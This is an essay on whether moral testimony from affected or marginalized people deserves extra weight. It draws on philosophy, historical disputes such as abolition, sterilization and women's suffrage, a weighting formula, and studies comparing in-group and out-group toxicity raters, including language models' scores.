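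Harman tentatively argues that testimony can justify true moral beliefs but not false ones. Everyone knows from experience that pain is bad and has seen how people react to ill treatment, and she thinks this evidence always outweighs false moral testimony. She makes an exception for moral beliefs that rest on false factual ones. On this view, a Massachusetts man who voted against women's suffrage in 1915 because women he trusted called it wrong would have had no justification. If he believed their prediction that it would break up families, he might have had one. But her theory would not have helped him decide which women to believe, since he could not tell in advance which side's testimony was false.

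Many philosophers think something is missing when a person takes moral beliefs from others. Alison Hills thinks it is understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a slightly different case. A person who merely defers may be unable to judge the new case. For example, a legislator who opposed eugenic sterilization only because its survivors condemned it might not have seen what was wrong with the later sterilizations in California's prisons.

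This is a reason to want more than deference, but it does not show that a person who lacks understanding should ignore what others tell him. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, uses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes racism and sexism but is bad at recognizing them. The women he lives with tell him that three men in the house are racist and sexist. Chamberlain says Peter should believe them and will probably understand why they are right sooner if he does. It matters that Peter knows he has missed such things before and has good reason to think the women are better judges. A hearer with no record of past judgments to compare would have less evidence about who judges better.

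### The case for a duty to defer

Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams think that deference is often a duty. Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, imagine a café whose all-gender toilet has a sign showing a mermaid or an alien. A non-binary customer tells the owner that the sign is harmful and does not explain why. They argue that the owner has good reason to believe this if three conditions hold:

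1. The owner justifiably believes that the customer knows more about the matter.
2. The owner has no good overriding reason to think the claim false.
3. The owner should trust the customer's assurance.

Some philosophers also argue for deference on moral grounds, because refusing to believe people about their own marginalization shows disrespect and repeats a long history of ignoring them. They think the moral and non-moral reasons together create a defeasible duty to defer, meaning one that stronger reasons can override, even if neither kind of reason would be enough alone.

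The moral reason explains why the owner should listen politely, but it is not evidence that the sign is harmful, because the owner would owe a mistaken customer the same respect. Only the first two conditions bear on whether affected people are reliable witnesses. The first is easy to satisfy here because the claim is close to the customer's own experience and nobody else has much at stake in a toilet sign. Deaf teachers in the 1880s were experts on life in a classroom where they could not follow the teacher. But a school also had to know how many pupils could learn to speak, and tests could settle that better than anyone's experience.

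Pearlman and Williams also distinguish believing a speaker from acting on what she says. They imagine a woman who says a teacher molested her, and who has lied about a related matter before. Her friend may be unable to believe her, but should still comfort her and warn her about sexual violence in a film they plan to watch. Acting on what someone says does not require much trust. Suppose the café owner thinks the sign has only a 30 percent chance of hurting anyone, but that the hurt would be ten times as bad as losing the joke. The expected harm of keeping the sign is then three times the loss from removing it, so the owner should take it down.

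The same reasoning would have spared many patients from sterilization. A superintendent who thought a patient was probably wrong to object should still have hesitated, because the operation was meant to be permanent and waiting usually did little harm. This reasoning gives less guidance when both choices carry large risks. In the 1880s, some experts told the parents of deaf children that signing would cut a child off from society, while others told them that a school without signs would leave the child ignorant.

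### Whose experience counts

The philosopher David Borman defends deference on broader grounds. As Chamberlain explains, Borman thinks each person is best placed to judge their own interests, so other people should accept "first-personal" moral testimony, such as "that's demeaning to me". His examples include testimony from Native Americans about whether a team called the Redskins is offensive, and from women who wear headscarves about whether a ban would liberate or oppress them.

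Borman's principle applies to everyone whose experience differs from the hearer's, including the powerful. A planter also knew his own interests best, and could truthfully have said that abolition would humiliate him. The principle therefore supports hearing more people but offers no way to decide between them when their interests conflict.

Chamberlain thinks that people's marginalization itself bears on whether to defer to them. He taught philosophy in an English prison, where a man he calls Nick told him it was a real injustice that prisoners had gone years without a boiled egg. Chamberlain believed him, though he still cannot fully explain what the injustice is. He suggests that a small deprivation feels different to someone who already suffers many others, and that outsiders can hardly imagine the combined effect. He applies the same idea when groups disagree. If men complain that women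 are unjustly taking their jobs and the women disagree, he would trust the women, because they know how the change fits with other injustices they have faced.

The egg is a good example of something an outsider would miss, but it is less clear that Nick's word should settle whether there was an injustice. Chamberlain suspects that the prison had sensible reasons, such as the difficulty of boiling hundreds of eggs safely. Nick may not have known them, just as a burglary victim may not know the burglar's circumstances. His testimony shows that going without eggs was worse than it sounds, and the kitchen staff could say how hard it would be to provide them.

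Pearlman and Williams believe that marginalized people can generally give reasons for their moral claims, though they may not have the time or the wish to do so. Chamberlain disagrees. He points out that women felt something was wrong with how men treated them at work before the term "sexual harassment" existed. He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about strange but harmless acts and found that most condemned them but could not say why.

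Haidt's experiments are awkward evidence for Chamberlain. They show that people often cannot explain their moral feelings, but those feelings may well have been mistaken, since the acts being judged harmed nobody. Many people once felt the same unexplained certainty that homosexuality was wrong. Chamberlain can reply that marginalized people's feelings come from experience of real harm, and in many cases this is true. But the hearer still needs some sign of that harm beyond a feeling the speaker cannot explain.

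Chamberlain wants philosophers to begin by trusting marginalized people and then to examine everyone's beliefs together over a long period. This is easier to defend than a duty to accept marginalized people's verdict and stop asking questions, because later discussion can correct a mistake.

### Whether oppression itself gives an advantage

Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more than others about their oppression, but argues that this is because they usually have more relevant experience and stronger motives to understand it. On this view, what oppression feels like is the only thing about it that outsiders cannot also learn. A well-informed outsider can therefore know as much about the rest, and an affected person who has seen or thought little may know less. Theodore Weld, who collected reports from southern newspapers, probably knew more about how slavery worked across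 the South than a slave who had spent his life on one farm.

Chamberlain and Dror differ partly over how much the exception covers. If an injustice consists largely in how people feel when others treat them a certain way, knowing the feeling is a large part of knowing the injustice. Chamberlain follows Borman in discussing Down syndrome, where people who do not know anyone with the condition tend to underestimate how good such lives can be. But both philosophers also credit special knowledge to relatives, who do not have the condition but have learned about it by living with someone who does. This suggests that closeness can provide much of the knowledge that Chamberlain attributes to being marginalized.

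Dror's view implies that hearers should rely less on a witness's group membership as they learn more about the witness. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, whose title refers to the study of inquiry, gives reasons to seek out evidence from oppressed people, which is a weaker demand than deferring to them. It also allows that a person's social position may stand in for things a hearer cannot observe. A commission that knows nothing about its witnesses except which ones were patients can reasonably expect to learn more from the patients. Once it learns that one patient spent two days in the hospital and that a nurse worked there for twenty years, it has much less reason to rely on those group labels.

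Standpoint theorists can accept much of this, since on Harding's account a group has to achieve its standpoint. For example, women arrived at the concept of "sexual harassment" by comparing experiences that each had thought of as private, working out what they had in common, and naming it. Other people could then look for it and argue about it. If such reflection produces the advantage, a hearer should ask what a witness has learned from others in her position as well as which group she belongs to.

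It is hard to recognize a standpoint without first deciding who is right. The anti-suffragists had also organized, published and argued for decades, and denying that they had a true standpoint because they reached the wrong conclusion would break Smyth's rule against circularity. Better signs would be whether a movement had listened to the poorer members of its group and whether it had answered its opponents' best evidence. The leaders of both suffrage movements had weaknesses on the first count.

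Walter and Mossner (2026) extend the question to emotion in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, asking whether oppressed people may have an "affective advantage" as well as an advantage in knowledge. If their anger or unease is often a response to real wrongs, it could be useful evidence before anyone can describe the wrong. To rely on it, a hearer would need to know how often those feelings are accurate, and Chamberlain's argument lacks the same information about testimony.

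### The people in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts that marginalized people have some advantages as witnesses. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he calls the main claims of standpoint theory "entirely unobjectionable" and faults the habits of deference that people use to apply them. The paper opens with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered to send Táíwò her notes so that he could write it. He flinched, though he could see that she meant well.

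One problem with deference is that journalists and professors can defer only to people they already meet. In *Elite Capture and Epistemic Deference* (2022), Táíwò says that the people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work, or among the 44 percent of the world's population without internet access. The people whom journalists and professors do meet may know little about such lives. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) summarizes his further objection that deference caricatures marginalized people and weakens relationships between people working for the same ends.

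Pearlman and Williams reply that their duty covers only what speakers say about their own experience. A well-paid Black professor can testify to racism among professors, but her colleagues should not treat her as speaking for all Black people. They add that hearers should seek out people from different parts of a group. This answers Táíwò if hearers do it, but it changes what the duty requires. Hearers can believe the customer at the counter in a moment, but before they can hear from people in prison, someone has to decide whom to look for, get permission and pay for the work.

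Deference is harder when members of the group disagree. Pearlman and Williams say that when equally well-placed speakers contradict one another, the hearer no longer has a duty to defer to any of them. If most of the group agrees, the hearer should suspend belief in what a dissenter says, or defer to the majority. These rules are reasonable for individual conversations, but in a public dispute such as the one over women's suffrage, they leave the hearer to make up his own mind, as he would have had to do without them.

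Listening to affected people is also not enough to establish whether they agree. British campaigners canvassed thousands of women in 1910 and could not agree on what most of the women wanted. A listener can mistake a frightened group for a united one. According to Douglass, slaves almost always told strangers that they were contented.

Pearlman and Williams also warn against quoting the one member of a group who happens to agree with you. Both opponents and supporters of a reform have an obvious reason to do this. But a lone dissenter may be right. In the 1950s, some gay organizations accepted the view that homosexuality was an illness. Someone who surveyed their members and sided with the majority might have dismissed the few who insisted they were well.

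### When outsiders say that preferences are adaptive

Adaptive preference could explain such disagreements, since perhaps only the contented members of a group have adapted. Without something like this idea, a reformer would have to count every statement of contentment as support for the existing practice.

The idea that people adapt to their circumstances also lets an outsider dismiss almost anything they say. He can attribute their contentment to adaptation and believe only their complaints, so their testimony cannot change his mind. Hammond did the reverse and believed only the praise. Pearlman and Williams raise a related problem about internalized oppression, in which a person accepts others' low view of their group. If a gay man says that his own attraction to men is morally reprehensible, for example, they would suspend belief in what he says if it contradicts the consensus among gay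 people.

When people adapt to a practice, their saying that they are content can become weaker evidence that the practice is just, but it rarely becomes evidence that the practice is unjust. If everyone in a group adapts completely, people will say they are content whether or not the practice wrongs them. The likelihood ratio of "I am content" is then 1, so hearing it should not change the hearer's view of whether the practice is just. To treat contentment as a sign of injustice, the hearer would have to show that people say they are content more often when a practice wrongs them than when it does not.

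A listener can look for signs of adaptation that do not depend on whether he likes the preference. One sign is a change over time. The boy at the Utah training school, for example, protested before he resigned himself to sterilization. Adaptation is a poor explanation for a view that a person has always held, including when she had other choices.

What people want once they have more choice can also help show whether their earlier preferences were adaptive. Many former patients in California disapproved of their sterilization after years outside the institution, which is consistent with some having accepted it because they saw no alternative. But people can also adapt to a new situation, as the Boston anti-suffragist who registered to vote in 1920 may have done, so their later behaviour is uncertain evidence about their earlier preferences.

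Testimony from people who have lived under both arrangements is especially useful. Someone who lost her sight at forty can compare her life before and after. If she says her life is still going well, an outsider who has never been blind has little basis for telling her that she has forgotten what she is missing. She too may have adapted, but his low opinion of blindness may come from lack of experience.

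A listener also needs to distinguish adaptation from fear. Someone whose wishes have really changed should give roughly the same answer to everyone, while a frightened person should answer differently when it is safer to complain. By this test, some of the contentment that white interviewers recorded among former slaves in the 1930s was probably caution. Having someone the speaker does not fear ask again can remedy caution, but it would not undo an adaptation.

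Finally, anyone who explains away a group's views should be able to say what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. Adolphe Bélanger did this when he explained away deaf people's support for signing. He said that those taught purely by speech might disagree, which someone could have checked by asking them.

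## Whether giving the affected more weight would have led to the right answers

Most people now think that ending slavery was right, that compulsory sterilization was wrong, that women should vote, that schools for the deaf should not have banned signing, and that homosexuality is not an illness. If they are correct, we can use these disputes to test rules for weighting testimony. If the people deciding at the time had given affected people's views more weight, whether they reached the right answer would usually have depended on which of those people's statements they used.

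| Proposed reform | What affected people seemed to say at the time | What they said when they could speak more freely | Extra weight for the first statements favours | Extra weight for the freer statements favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending slavery | Slaves told visitors that they were content | Fugitives almost all condemned slavery | Keeping slavery | Ending it |
| Compulsory sterilization | Six-sevenths of 173 patients reported no regret | Most former patients interviewed in 1962 disapproved | Sterilizing | Not sterilizing |
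| Votes for women | 23 percent of women who took a side in the League's canvass were in favour | 85 percent said yes in Geneva in 1952, but only 40 percent wanted the full vote in Zurich in 1955 | Refusing the vote | Granting it in Geneva, refusing the full vote in Zurich |
| Teaching deaf children without signs | Pupils at Milan performed well in speech | The deaf congress of 1889 wanted both speech and signs | Ending signing | Keeping it |
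| Removing homosexuality from the list of disorders | Patients asked psychiatrists for treatment | Kameny, Gittings and Fryer said they were not ill | Keeping the diagnosis | Removing it |

Giving more weight to the statements that were easiest to hear would have favoured the wrong answer in every dispute. Giving more weight to the freer statements would have favoured the right answer in four disputes and had a mixed result on votes for women. This doesn't establish a success rate of four in five, because the fugitives, congress delegates and activists who made the freer statements were the people most likely to object, and nobody took a fair sample of the groups they came from.

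### A formula for weighting

Let *a* be the share of affected people who favour a reform, and *p* the share of everyone else who favours it. Let *w* be the weight that the affected have as a group, from 0 (nobody counts their views) to 1 (only their views count). Then

support = w × a + (1 − w) × p

and the society adopts the reform if support is above one half. All the shares below are illustrative except 0.86, which comes from the sterilizers' survey.

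| Example | a | p | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.75w | Passes once w exceeds 0.4 |
| Sterilization, if few patients wanted it | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.50w | Fails once w exceeds 0.2 |
| Sterilization, according to the survey | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.26w | Passes at every w |
| Votes for women | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.05w | Fails at every w |

If everyone's view counts equally, *w* is the group's share of the population. About one American in seven was a slave in the 1840s, so support for abolition would have been only 0.31 with equal weighting. To raise *w* to 0.4, each slave's view would have had to count four times as much as a free person's. In a smaller group, each member's view would need far more weight. If one person in a thousand was a patient in a state hospital, a *w* of 0.2 would require each patient's view to count about 250 times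 as much as anyone else's.

The two rows on sterilization differ only in what the patients supposedly wanted. If the survey was right, giving patients' testimony more weight would have strengthened the case for operating on them. A rule that gives testimony more weight does so even when people testified out of fear.

The example of votes for women has a different problem. Giving affected people's views more weight can change the result only when most of them disagree with most other people. It can therefore stop a majority from overriding the affected group, but it cannot correct a mistake that both groups share.

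There is still a mathematical reason to expect weighting to work. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. They prove that if all voters vote for their own interests, and each vote is weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose, the option with the greatest total benefit wins. Suppose a law would benefit two people by 3 units each and harm a third by 10. The law would pass two to one if the votes were equal, but weighting them by stake would defeat it 10 to 6. The weights can also count a loss for more if the person who bears it is already badly off.

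The proof assumes that people vote for their own interests. That assumption fails for a patient who praises her operation because she fears the hospital, and for a woman who has adapted to having no vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call adaptive preferences a particularly difficult case and leave it unresolved. Angell and Huseby describe how giving badly-off people more weight could backfire. A poor man with a mistaken idea of justice helps to elect a president whose policies make him poorer. His vote then counts for more at the next election, and he uses it to re-elect her.

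### Two Swiss cities

Women could not vote in Swiss federal elections until 1971, so officials were able to survey them about the vote using methods that British and American campaigners lacked in 1910. In August 1955, enumerators who were already visiting every household in Zurich for a business census left anonymous forms for the city's Swiss women over 20. According to Zürcher Statistische Nachrichten's *Zürcher Frauenbefragung 1955* (1955), 132,904 women returned them, about 84 percent of those eligible. Of these, 39.8 percent wanted the same vote as men, 39.7 percent wanted a vote only on schools, churches and welfare, and 19.3 percent wanted no vote at all.

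When Swiss men voted on women's suffrage in federal matters in February 1959, 36.2 percent of voters in the canton of Zurich voted yes, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Bundesbeschluss über die Einführung des Frauenstimm- und -wahlrechts in eidgenössischen Angelegenheiten*. The two polls covered slightly different areas and questions, but their results are close to the illustrative 0.40 and 0.35, so the full vote fails at every *w*. American men were no more supportive at first. Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures* lists yes shares of 22 to 34 percent in five state votes between 1867 and 1882.

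The result depends heavily on the wording of the question. If the proposal had been to give women at least a limited vote, *a* would have been about 0.80. Assuming that men would have supported a limited vote at least as much as a full one, the proposal would have passed with any *w* above 0.32, and possibly with a lower one.

Geneva held an official ballot of its women in November 1952. The Canton of Geneva reports 35,972 votes for women's suffrage and 6,436 against, or 85 percent in favour. The following June the canton's men rejected it, with 42.8 percent in favour. With these figures, suffrage passes if *w* exceeds 0.17, and adding the two ballots together gives a two-to-one majority in favour. Geneva's men finally accepted women's suffrage in March 1960, so counting the women's votes would have introduced it about seven years earlier.

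But only 58 percent of eligible women had voted. If officials had counted the other 30,000 or so as opponents, as the Boston remonstrants wanted to do in 1895, *a* would have fallen to 0.496 and the reform would have failed at every *w*.

It is hard to say why Geneva and Zurich gave such different results. Opinion may have differed between them, but suffrage groups also campaigned in Geneva, urging women to vote yes out of solidarity, and the ballot had no middle option. A 1951 poll of 2,000 women in French- and German-speaking Switzerland had found a majority against suffrage. Some women's views did not fit a simple yes or no. In a 1946 street survey reprinted by Swissinfo, Mrs Surbeck, a vegetable seller from Zurich, said she was in favour in principle but had "no time for politics". She might have supported the vote on one form and declined it on another.

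### Reports, refusals and requests

A society could instead give extra weight only to affected people's first-hand reports and leave the moral verdict to everyone. This would have helped Carrie Buck, whose account of her pregnancy would have undermined the state's main evidence against her. It would also have helped gay people in 1973, because Spitzer's definition of a disorder depended on whether they were distressed and could manage their lives. In the deaf schools, Chambellan's report that pupils repeated questions without understanding them could have led to proper tests.

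Giving more weight to affected people's reports of their experience would have helped less with slavery and women's suffrage. A planter could accept every report of a whipping and still think he was entitled to own people. Lady Jersey and a laundress could both describe their lives accurately without settling whether either should vote. Relying on these reports alone leaves the moral judgment to people who may profit from the practice.

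A veto would let each person refuse to have something done to them, however many others in their group accept it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reach a similar rule from their principle of proportional power. They think only the person herself has a stake in her thoughts, movements and physical integrity, so she should have all the power over them. A veto would have prevented compulsory sterilization without any survey, because the 25 patients with regrets would not have had to outnumber the other 148. Doctors would also have had to tell Doris Buck what they were planning, since nobody can refuse an operation she does not know about. For the veto to work, though, patients must lose nothing by refusing, and at Sonoma a patient who refused might not have been released.

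A veto would also have ended slavery, since every slave could have refused to be owned. It suits the other disputes less well. Young deaf children could not have used it wisely, and a diagnosis is a judgment that a doctor can make about someone without touching them. If every woman could have refused to obey laws she had no part in making, no government could have functioned.

A veto also cannot be absolute, because a burglar could then refuse to go to prison. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept limits when a person's choices harm others, but eugenicists relied on that same exception. State laws required that sterilization serve the "good of society", and *Sterilized for the Good of the State* examines how officials on three state panels judged whether a patient threatened it. An exception for harm to others should therefore require strong evidence of that harm.

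It also matters who holds the veto. The South Carolina politician John C. Calhoun wanted major interest groups to be able to block federal policy. He did not list the groups, but according to *John C. Calhoun and the Need for Concurrent Majorities*, slave-owning planters were certainly among them. His version of the veto would have protected slavery. To avoid this, a veto must cover only what others do to a person, not that person's loss of power over someone else.

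Under a third rule, the state grants a liberty to anyone who asks for it unless opponents can show that it would seriously harm other people. Swiss suffragists argued similarly that women were entitled to the vote even if only a minority wanted it. The rule would have favoured the 52,865 women in Zurich who asked for the full vote, slaves who wanted freedom, deaf adults who wanted to sign, and the woman with Huntington's disease who wished that she had been sterilized earlier.

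One problem is that people ask for liberties that do not help them. The presumption would have let Spitzer's participants seek therapy to change their sexual orientation, whether or not it worked. Another problem is that people disagree about what counts as a liberty. Slaveholders wanted to be free to take their slaves to Kansas, and the antis could point out that a vote gives a woman some power over her neighbours. The harm to others is obvious in the slaveholders' case, but the antis had little evidence that women's votes would harm anyone. The presumption also does not help people who are too frightened to ask.

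Together, a veto and a presumption for liberty would have given the right answer on slavery, sterilization and votes for women, without requiring an estimate of *a*. This is encouraging, but it is easy to find rules that fit a few cases whose answers are already known.

### The problem of hindsight

These disputes are famous largely because most people now think the affected were wronged. Suppose affected people objected in 100 past disputes and were right in 60 and wrong in 40. If historians still write about 30 of the cases where the affected were right but only 2 of those where they were wrong, a reader of history will conclude that affected people are right 94 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

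In some less famous disputes, giving the affected more weight could have led to the wrong answer. Many drivers objected when governments made them wear seat belts, and few people now want to repeal those laws. Drivers were affected in the narrow sense that the laws applied to them. Giving their objections more weight might have delayed the laws, and a strict veto would have exempted anyone who refused.

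The disputes are also too few and too closely connected to count as independent tests. The historian Christopher Brown, whose work is discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds that slaves in many societies resisted slavery but that no lasting movement to abolish it arose before the British one in the eighteenth century. If so, the later abolitions in many countries are closer to one test than to dozens. Many early American campaigners for women's rights had been abolitionists and had learned how to argue and organize from that campaign.

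Hindsight affects the numbers as well as the choice of cases. Nobody polled slaves about abolition, and the figure of 0.95 seems reasonable partly because readers already know that slavery was terrible. If *a* had been 0.70, abolition would have needed a *w* above 0.6, and no weight would have been enough if *a* had been 0.50 or less.

Today's verdicts also depend on who won. People who grew up with women voting may approve of it partly because they are used to it, just as the antis in London and Boston each accepted the limits they already lived with. If Anderson is right about contention, the later verdicts deserve more trust, but anyone testing a weighting rule still needs a fairer sample. For example, a researcher could take every law one legislature considered in a given decade that would have imposed something on a particular group. She would record what the group said about each law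 before looking at how later generations judged it.

### Slaveholders, taxpayers and future children

The calculation for abolition counted slaveholders among everyone else. But if "affected" means anyone whose interests are at stake, slaveholders belong in the same group as their slaves. Suppose there were two members of slaveholding families for every three slaves, and all those family members opposed abolition. Then *a* falls from 0.95 to 0.57, and with *p* unchanged, abolition passes only if *w* exceeds 0.81.

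Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable principle has a moral filter that excludes offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Most people would now use it to exclude a planter's interest in owning slaves. But Hammond thought slavery was good for slaves, and would have denied that the filter applied to him. To use it against him, a society would first have had to decide that slavery was harmful, which was one of the main points in dispute.

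Counting interests can also exclude people whose judgment turned out to be good. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that the principle excludes some people from decisions as well as including others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and would give no formal power to people with no stake. If a society had applied their rule strictly to slavery, a Boston abolitionist with no money in cotton might have had no vote, while a planter would have had one.

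Taxpayers had a stake in sterilization because they paid for the institutions. An example in the Australian National University's *Thesis Proposal Review* suggests why that stake didn't entitle them to a say over the operation. Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's proposal. Her answer will affect Sherlock, but he gains no right to influence it. Similarly, taxpayers can reasonably argue about how much an institution should spend, but the chance of saving money doesn't entitle them to a say in whether a patient is sterilized.

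*Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and rejects five possible reasons for giving affected people a share of power, including self-government and the protection of their interests. If that is right, proportional voting loses much of its appeal. The case for treating affected people as witnesses would still hold, because it depends on what they know.

Eugenicists also said they were protecting future children from inherited disease and unfit parents. Anyone can claim to speak for such children, because they cannot be asked what they think and sterilization is meant to ensure that they never exist. Carrie Buck's daughter, Vivian, was the kind of child that Virginia's law was meant to prevent, and she made the honour roll. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö uses future generations to look for the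 point at which adding up interests has to give way to an epistemic model, which treats democracy as a way of finding the right answer. For sterilization, that would have meant finding out what patients' children were actually like, which eugenicists rarely did.

### Those who cannot testify

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who cannot represent themselves. A person who can partly judge her own interests would keep a share of power proportional to that ability, and the rest would go to whoever was most likely to represent her interests correctly. They think parents usually know a child's short-term interests best, but they would leave children's long-term political interests to the whole electorate.

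Much then depends on who chooses the trustee. Carrie Buck had a guardian and a lawyer, and both helped the superintendent get his test case. Deaf children had several possible trustees in 1880, including their parents, their hearing teachers and deaf adults. The deaf adults were strongly qualified because they had once been deaf children, although many had gone to a different kind of school.

Someone must also decide who needs a trustee. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would set a threshold of competence that officials can defend in public, and treat everyone above it equally. They suspect that modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with milder cognitive disabilities. But in the 1920s Virginia's doctors publicly defended the label "feeble-minded" and the Supreme Court accepted it, so such a threshold would not have protected Buck unless someone had properly tested her diagnosis.

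Animals can never speak for themselves in this sense. Animal Charity Evaluators compares today's animal advocates with British abolitionists because both drew attention to victims who could not plead their own case, but the comparison is only partly right, since Equiano and Prince pleaded theirs in print. With animals, there is no *a* to put into the formula. If a society leaves them out of it, only people decide, and many of them benefit from using animals. Animals' behaviour is still some evidence. An animal that struggles to get out of a cage shows that it dislikes being there, much as escapes from plantations showed what slaves thought of their treatment. But people must still work out for themselves whether it is wrong to keep the animal in the cage.

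## Experiments comparing affected and unaffected raters

Researchers cannot fairly poll slaves from the 1840s, but they can show the same present-day comment or picture to members of the group it is about and to other people, then compare their answers. Most of these experiments use online abuse, because companies need labelled examples to train programs that detect it. Raters who belong to a comment's target group are called in-group raters, and the others are called out-group raters. In-group raters are affected only in a weak sense, since an insult to women in general usually does less harm to a woman who reads it than a law against women voting did.

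### Early comparisons

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, collected 382,500 ratings of 25,500 comments from a news commenting platform that had closed. Searches for mentions of African Americans and of LGBTQ people each supplied a third of the comments, and the rest were on other subjects. Every comment received five ratings from each of three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. The instructions defined a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it was likely to make people leave the discussion.

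The average differences were small. African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, and LGBTQ raters had only about 4 percent higher odds of giving a harsher rating. The largest gap was on threats, where the odds of a harsher rating were about 22 percent higher in the LGBTQ pool and 40 percent higher in the African American pool. On insults, African American raters were slightly more lenient than the control pool.

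On about 12 percent of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The specialized pool's score was higher about as often as it was lower. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This is some evidence that belonging to the group affects ratings, but comments about race and sexuality may also divide people within each pool, and an average of five ratings varies a good deal by chance. The firm that recruited the raters had tested candidates, explained their mistakes to them and kept the highest scorers. All three pools had therefore learned much the same standard, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

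Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used a sample that matched the U.S. population by sex, age and race. For part of their POPQUORN dataset, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white raters did. Men and women did not differ significantly, but non-binary raters gave scores 0.24 points lower than men's. In another task, Black raters found the same emails more polite than other groups did, so they were not simply harsher judges. Pei and Jurgens did not match comments to the groups they were about, so the study shows that a rater's background can matter but not that people judge attacks on their own group differently.

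### ModelCitizens

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans and collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ, Mexican and Muslim people. Three raters who belonged to the group discussed and three who did not judged each post on a five-point scale. The posts came from a machine-generated collection, and a language model added an earlier comment and a reply to most of them to imitate a Reddit conversation.

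In-group and out-group raters disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5 percent of cases. Out-group raters were usually the ones who called the post toxic, particularly when it was about women, LGBTQ people or Jews. For posts about Asians, in-group raters more often saw harm that out-group raters had missed. The two kinds of disagreement were more balanced for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims.

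Some of this disagreement would occur even if the groups had identical views. If 30 percent of people in each group consider a post toxic, and each panel of three decides by majority, a panel will call the post toxic about 22 percent of the time, and two such panels will disagree about 34 percent of the time. But chance would make each side the stricter one equally often. Out-group raters were stricter for some groups and more lenient for Asians, and this is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5 percent figure.

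The researchers then trained the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 other posts.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on the test posts |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on human ratings, whoever gave them. The model trained on in-group labels scored 0.3 percentage points higher than the one trained on combined labels, or about two posts, and 2.9 points higher than the one trained on out-group labels, or about nineteen posts. But the test used in-group ratings as the correct answers, and a model trained on one group's labels should be better at predicting that group's labels. If the test had used out-group ratings instead, the order might well have been reversed.

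Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group ratings should be the "gold standard" for detecting toxicity. Their accuracy figures cannot support this, because the test treated in-group ratings as correct. A better argument for their view is that raters were asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group, and members of that group are good witnesses to their own reactions. Whether a website should delete the post is a further question, in which the person who wrote it also has a stake.

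### Ableist comments in the United States

Ableism is prejudice against disabled people. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to each rate up to ten social media comments for toxicity and for ableism on a ten-point scale. The comments came from a set of 200, of which the researchers had classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not. Four language models and several commercial toxicity detectors, including Google's Perspective, rated all 200 comments.

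| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 2.53 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | – | 1.90 | – |

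Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled raters did. The two groups hardly differed on the other comments, so disabled raters were not just stricter about everything. The AI models of the time did worst on backhanded compliments. One comment said "autism makes you smart" and advised considering it a gift. Disabled raters gave it a toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Some models also rated comments as ableist when disabled people did not. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, and Claude scored it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled raters scored it 1.33.

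Some disabled raters explained their scores with facts that others could check. One rater responded to a comment that a blind person cannot have migraines caused by light by pointing out that many legally blind people have some sight. A non-disabled rater who learned this could see what was wrong with the comment without deferring to anyone.

Disabled raters were stricter than other people in Phutane and colleagues' study, whereas in-group raters in ModelCitizens were mostly more lenient. The choice of comments probably explains part of the difference. Phutane and colleagues found many of their comments by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called out ableism, so their set contains many remarks that some disabled people had already objected to and few that would bother only non-disabled people.

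The wording of the question may explain more. In ModelCitizens, out-group raters had to guess how other people would react. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked raters separately about their own reactions and other people's. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts. On average, raters judged the images more harmful to others than to themselves. If people generally overestimate how much others mind, out-group raters will tend to call a post toxic when the people it is about do not.

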